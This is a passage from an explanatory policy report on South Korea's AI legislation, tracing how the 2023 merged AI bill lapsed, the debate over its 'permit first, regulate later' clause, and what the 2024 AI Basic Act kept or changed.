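The two sides disagreed about what the bill contained. Oh wrote that it did not require providers to control AI's risks, penalize them for failing to do so, or give injured people a remedy. Shin & Kim lists two duties for high-risk AI, notice and trust measures. According to Park and colleagues, industry objected that the merged bill's high-risk requirements were too stringent.

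The notice duty is fairly easy to reconcile with Oh's claim. Telling people that a product uses high-risk AI may help them avoid the product but does not make it safer, so one can reasonably say that the duty does not control the risk.

The trust measures are harder to explain away. The best guide to what they might have been is a 2024 bill by Jung Jeom-sik, which Chang and colleagues consider not significantly different from the merged bill apart from the missing permit-first clause. According to the 2024 opinion, Jung's bill required businesses dealing with high-risk AI to:

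- set up and run a risk management plan
- keep documents showing what they had done to make the AI trustworthy
- explain its results, main criteria and training data, as far as technically possible
- set up a plan to protect users
- have people supervise the AI
- carry out any further measures that the national AI committee decided on

On any ordinary reading, these are obligations to control risk. If the merged bill contained something similar, Oh was wrong about the text, though he had a point about its likely effect. Jinbonet and its allies put it more carefully in 2024, writing that the article was a duty in form but had little content and no penalty, so it would have almost no practical effect.

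If a company had written a two-page risk plan for its hiring software and then forgotten about it, it would have been hard to say under a text like Jung's whether the plan was good enough, and the company would not have been fined if it wasn't. The 2024 opinion concedes that it is difficult to attach penalties to such vague duties, and asks for both more specific duties and penalties. The ministry answered that penalties needed social consensus, and the groups asked in reply whether the rest of the bill didn't need it too.

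The lack of enforcement therefore explains most of the disagreement about duties. The groups' case also rested on the lack of remedies, since a fine on the company would not have compensated the rejected applicant.

Unenforced duties might still have had some effect. A court could have considered a missing risk plan when deciding whether a company had been negligent, and a later Assembly could have added fines to the existing duties. This may be part of why industry objected to them. But until then, companies could have ignored the duties with little to fear.

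### Would the clause have blocked later rules?

The "permit first, regulate later" clause probably would not have legally prevented stricter regulation, because a later Assembly could have passed a stricter statute whenever it had the votes. Deleting the clause would not have changed much, because the general presumption in the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations would have remained.

The practical obstacles to regulating later were more serious. The 2024 opinion argues that once companies have built a harmful kind of AI, they will resist a ban, and that letting them develop products the state may later prohibit is bad for industry too. The government opposed bans because only the EU had them and they could hinder industrial development. If that remained its position, regulation might have been long delayed.

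Regulating later also depends on finding out what went wrong. Anyone who used the chatbot Lee Luda could see its offensive remarks, and critics noticed them within weeks. But an applicant rejected by hiring software sees only the rejection. Unless the company keeps records and someone has the power to inspect them, the government may never get the evidence that is supposed to trigger regulation.

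Some of the groups' demands were compatible with permitting first. Duties to keep logs and report accidents would not have required approval before release, and they would have made it easier for the state to step in afterwards. A bill with both the principle and these duties would have answered one of the groups' best objections, but it would not have satisfied them, because they also wanted bans and an independent regulator.

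Chang and colleagues report that the ministry instead removed the permit-first clause and said it had taken civil society's opinions into account, but did not strengthen companies' duties. The groups continued to oppose the bill. Chang and colleagues also report that the ministry told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views."

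## Why the bill lapsed in May 2024, and what the later law kept

The subcommittee approved the merged bill on 14 February 2023, but the full Science and ICT Committee never took the next step of voting on it. Legal 500's *TMT*, a legal directory entry, says that progress on the bill stalled. None of the accounts of the bill mentions a debate in the full committee in the fifteen months before the Assembly's term ended.

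The early stages had gone quickly. The subcommittee approved the merged text 69 days after Yoon Doo-hyun introduced the bill it was based on.

### Two stricter bills

Members introduced two rival bills in 2023. The first was the AI Liability Act of 28 February, which Park and colleagues describe as an accountability bill with civil penalties. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023) gives the text in translation. The bill's stated reasons include privacy violations, discrimination by algorithms, and ChatGPT, which had gained a million users within five days.

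The bill used almost the same seven high-risk categories as Yoon Young-chan's 2021 bill, but AI in those categories would count as high-risk only if a presidential decree designated it as such. Companies would not have had to guess what "AI related to human life" meant, but nothing would have been high-risk until the government issued the decree.

Developers of high-risk AI would have had to assess dangers to life and physical safety, keep records, and have people supervise the system. Businesses using it would have had to monitor it and notify users in advance. Users could have asked for an explanation, objected, or demanded data to check whether the AI had put them at a disadvantage. If the company refused, a government committee could have ordered it to provide the data within seven days.

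The text contains no fines, so "civil penalties" probably refers to damages. A company that broke its duties would have had to compensate users for the harm, but could have avoided or reduced its liability by proving, for example, that it had not been negligent. That burden of proof would have helped someone rejected by hiring software, but she would first have had to show that she was a "user" of it. Yoon Doo-hyun's bill had the same problem.

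The Liability Act had its own version of "permit first, regulate later". Under Article 17, anyone could develop or use AI, and the government "shall restrict it" if it harmed people's life, body or property, or was likely to. This required the government to act and let it act before anyone was hurt. But "life, body, and property" does not clearly cover discrimination or surveillance, which were among the critics' main concerns.

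The second rival bill, the AI Accountability and Regulation Act, came later in 2023. It referred to permitting first but also included outright bans and criminal penalties, a combination that Park and colleagues found incongruous.

Both rival bills also lapsed. The law firm Lee & Ko (2024) counts nine AI bills that expired with the 21st Assembly, which matches the seven merged bills plus these two. The rival bills may have made the merged bill look weak by comparison, but there is no sign that they caused the delay.

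### April and May 2024

Voters elected a new Assembly on 10 April 2024, which left the old one seven weeks to pass the bill. On 16 April the Ministry of Science and ICT held the first meeting of a group of 20 legal and industry experts advising the government on AI law. According to the headline of Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*, the meeting urged the Assembly to pass the bill.

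The article attributes this appeal to unnamed speakers in the discussion, who said that passing the bill before the term ended would reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. The vice minister, Kang Do-hyun, spoke about Korea's future regulatory system, and none of his quoted remarks mentions the bill. The ministry supported the bill, so it may well have agreed with the speakers, but the article is weak evidence that the ministry formally made this appeal.

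The ministry was still defending the bill's lack of penalties in May. In their joint statement of 20 May, Minbyun's digital committee and its allies quoted the ministry's explanation that "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry." They saw this as inconsistent with the ministry's calls to prevent the abuse of deepfakes.

There may also have been talks about a last-minute deal. A November 2024 Asia Economy article recalls speculation that the parties might agree on the bill in May, but does not say who was negotiating or on what terms. By 28 May, Maeil Business Newspaper's *Fears grow that advanced industries bills will be scrapped* (2024) was reporting that the bill would probably fail.

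The Assembly held its last plenary session that afternoon. According to Asia Economy's *Farewell 21st National Assembly... K-Chips and AI Bills Also Disappear*, major standing committees had not met, so the AI bill could not reach the floor. The bill lapsed the next day.

It is unclear whether the ministry had given up the permit-first clause by then. In August 2023 the Human Rights Commission was still asking for its deletion, and Jung Jeom-sik's bill in the next Assembly did not contain it, so the ministry probably changed its mind in between. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*, a report on the lapse, still lists the principle among the bill's provisions, though it may be describing the original text. The ministry could only propose a change, which the committee would have had to adopt, and there is no record that it did.

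### Why the committee did not act

Civil society groups had asked the full committee not to take up the bill, and it didn't, but their request alone probably doesn't explain why. In December 2024, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act despite objections from many of the same groups. In an article for APC, Jinbonet's president, Byoung-il Oh, complains that no lawmaker fought for citizens' safety and rights. If the groups had no ally in the Assembly in 2024, they are unlikely to have blocked a bill by themselves a year earlier.

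The activist groups probably had more influence over the content of the law. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) argues that the ministry modeled its approach on the EU's partly because it had to convince these groups and progressive lawmakers. Park opposes EU-style laws and has no reason to overstate the activists' influence, so the paper is better evidence of it than their own account.

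The Human Rights Commission's opinion is a weaker explanation for the bill's lapse. The Speaker received it in August 2023, after the bill had been waiting for six months, and the Assembly was free to ignore it.

Industry opposition is also unlikely to have caused the bill to lapse. Speakers at the April meeting wanted it passed, and industry complained when it lapsed. There had been some objections: BSA had called binding legislation premature, and some companies thought the high-risk duties were too strict.

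Another theory is that concerns about generative AI and deepfakes kept the bill from passing. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, gives this explanation in a quote in Andrews's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. Min was interpreting events as an outsider, and the article misdates the 21st Assembly to 2021–2023.

The theory is still plausible. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week before Yoon Doo-hyun introduced his bill, and none of the accounts of the merged bill mentions rules for generative AI. By August 2024, the science ministry was preparing such rules for the next bill, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. But the committee could have added them to the old bill, so the theory explains a pause for redrafting better than fifteen months of inaction.

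The committee may also have been waiting for the EU to finish its AI Act, though none of the participants quoted in these accounts gives this as a reason. The timing fits, since the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 and the final text in March 2024. But Asia Economy says the EU's progress gave the Korean bill momentum. At the April meeting, some speakers argued that Korea needed different rules from the EU's because it had its own AI industry.

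There is better evidence for party conflict. Asia Economy blames "extreme partisan confrontations" for the 21st Assembly's record-low passage rate. Several times the Assembly forced through a disputed bill, such as one appointing a special prosecutor, and the president vetoed it. Even uncontroversial bills stalled. A bill against leaks of industrial technology had few opponents and needed only the Legislation and Judiciary Committee's approval, but the committee did not meet, so the bill lapsed on the same day as the AI bill.

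The Science and ICT Committee had its own quarrels over broadcasting. Asia Economy's *Branded as the 'Perennial Last Place'* reports that in June 2021 the parties fought over whether to request an audit of the Seoul broadcaster TBS while 314 items awaited the committee's attention. Broadcasting disputes could hold up other work, but this one happened 20 months before the AI bills were merged. Members from both parties still agreed on the merged text, so the committee could make progress on AI despite the hostility between the parties.

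The Assembly was also slow in general. Bills that passed took an average of 599 days from introduction to final vote, and Yoon Doo-hyun's bill had only 539 days before the term ended. At that pace it would have lapsed even without any special obstacle, although its fast start suggested it could beat the average.

The election explains why nobody rescued the bill in its last weeks. Of the seven original sponsors, only Min Hyung-bae won a seat in the next Assembly, so most of the people with a personal stake in the bill were leaving. But it does not explain why the committee failed to act in the spring and summer of 2023, when the election was still far off.

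The next Assembly's record suggests that the bill lapsed mainly because party leaders had not made it a priority. On 13 November 2024 the two main parties' policy chiefs agreed on an AI law. The subcommittee approved a text eight days later, and the plenary passed it 35 days after that, even though civil society still objected and generative AI had become more important. The comparison is imperfect because by then the permit-first clause was gone and the EU had finished its own act. The explanation is also an inference from the timing, since no participant quoted in these accounts says that party leaders had neglected the 2023 bill.

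### Reactions to the lapse

Industry mainly feared uncertainty. An unnamed insider told Asia Economy that companies needed a legal foundation to bring AI to market, and that their survival would be at risk if later rules forced them to shut down services. This is an odd argument for a bill that put off regulation, because its permit-first clause would not have protected a company from a future ban. Civil society groups had made much the same point against the clause.

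The newspaper expected the new Assembly to take a long time to pass a law, partly because so few of the sponsors were returning and partly because the dispute over "permit first, regulate later" was likely to start again. But the Assembly passed one in less than seven months.

The civil society groups had no reason to regret the bill's lapse, but they still wanted an AI law. In their statement of 20 May, they had already called on the next Assembly to pass one that would regulate AI's risks and protect people's safety and rights.

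### The second attempt

The new Assembly held its first major discussion of AI legislation at a committee hearing in September 2024. The Korea Times' *Experts debate whether AI legislation should prioritize promotion or regulation* (2024) reports that Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, recommended starting with minimal standards and amending them as needed. By late October members had introduced 11 AI bills. Lee & Ko thought these differed little in basic structure from the previous Assembly's bills.

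The final law merged 19 bills. According to Shin & Kim, members of the governing party had sponsored five, opposition members had sponsored twelve, and members of both sides had jointly sponsored two. Min Hyung-bae was again among the sponsors.

The subcommittee still worked in a hurry. Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports concern that it dealt with the minister's power to investigate companies in a single day, and some lawmakers' offices complained that they had too much work to review policies carefully. According to Oh, the subcommittee met only twice on the whole law. But this time the full committee approved the text within five days, on 26 November, according to the OECD. The plenary passed it on 26 December with 260 of 264 votes.

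| | Merged bill of 2023 | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permit-first principle | Yes | No explicit principle |
| Extra duties | High-risk AI | High-impact AI and very large models |
| Generative AI | No known rules | Notice and labels |
| Banned uses | None known | None |
| Penalties | None known | Fines of up to 30 million won |
| Remedies for people affected | None known | None |

### What happened to "permit first"

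The later law dropped the explicit principle of "permit first, regulate later". The official list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes basic principles, ethics principles and duties for businesses, but no article on permitting first. Article 1 now puts the protection of "human rights and dignity" first among the law's purposes, followed by quality of life and national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

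Much of the approach remains in practice. The act does not create a general licensing system, so companies can still release most AI without asking the government first. The general presumption in the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations also still applies. The main difference is that some duties now apply from the moment of release, and the ministry can enforce them without waiting for harm.

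### From high-risk to high-impact AI

The law replaced "high-risk" with "high-impact", a term that Sangchul Park traces to Canada's proposed AI and Data Act. Like the Korean bill of 2023, the Canadian bill never passed. It expired on 6 January 2025, when Canada's parliamentary session ended, eleven days after the Korean Assembly passed its law.

The new definition is close to the one in Yoon Doo-hyun's bill. It keeps both of that bill's conditions, the government's power to extend the list of areas by decree, and most of the areas on the list, including recruitment. The Assembly added transport, decisions by public bodies that affect the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren to the list.

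The act narrowed the biometrics category. Yoon's bill listed the analysis of biometric information in general, while the act lists it only for criminal investigations and arrests. Police face recognition is therefore clearly on the list, but a shop's system for scanning customers' faces would be on it only if it fell under another category.

The Assembly also kept Yoon's broad definition of AI word for word, though BSA and the civil society groups had criticized it. But it added a separate definition of an "AI system" that resembles the OECD's, and defined high-impact AI as a kind of AI system.

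Companies' duties are clearer in the later act than in anything known about the merged bill. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, lists Article 34's requirements for high-impact AI. They range from a risk management plan to human oversight and closely follow those in Jung Jeom-sik's bill. The act also covers impact assessments, which the Human Rights Commission had wanted to make compulsory, but Min says it only encourages them.

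A job applicant rejected by biased hiring software would be only slightly better off under the act than under the merged bill. The software would be high-impact AI, and its provider would need a plan for explaining its results. The applicant would also fit the act's definition of "affected persons", but as Oh points out, the act gives them no rights or remedies. According to Sangchul Park, the ministry's later rules also shifted protection away from affected persons and towards "users", which include businesses that buy AI, such as the employer in this case.

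### Generative AI and very large models

Rules for generative AI are the clearest addition. Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must label its output. The act also requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor safety incidents. The government's draft decree set the threshold for these models at 10^26 operations (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* makes clear that this is the amount of computing used to train a model, although Lee describes it as a computer's speed.

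Labels can help viewers recognize a fake, but they do little for the person it depicts. Lee gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require a watermark on such an image, but victims would have to rely on other laws, such as Korea's criminal law on sexual deepfakes.

### Penalties

The act's penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's act allows fines of up to 35 million euros, roughly 2,000 times as much. Lee counts only four situations that can trigger a penalty, including a foreign company's failure to appoint a representative in Korea.

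The minister's power to issue orders may be more useful. Under Article 40(3), the minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of the act if an investigation finds one. The minister could therefore order a hiring software company with no risk plan to write one, whereas under the merged bill, as far as is known, the company could have ignored the duty.

### Civil society's verdict

Jinbonet was disappointed with the law. In his article for APC, Oh objects that it bans no uses of AI, defines high-impact providers too narrowly, and sets inadequate penalties. He also criticizes a new exemption for AI used in defense and national security. Asia Economy reported that the subcommittee had considered banning some kinds of AI but dropped the idea because industry feared excessive regulation.

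Oh is right that the groups lost on most of their main demands, but the law partly meets some of them. Companies must document and supervise high-impact AI and can face orders and fines. The groups had asked for all of this in some form, and the merged bill had apparently offered much less.

### The law in 2026

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. As of December 2026, companies therefore have legal duties but little risk of a fine. In a survey of 101 Korean AI startups in December 2025, the month before the act took effect, 98 percent said they were unprepared to comply.

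The Assembly has already amended the act, mainly to promote AI further. The remaining amendments, including measures to increase public-sector use of AI, took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). More changes are likely. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has opened a formal review with industry, academics and civil society. A bill introduced on 26 June 2026 would also clarify when developers can use non-personal data to build AI.
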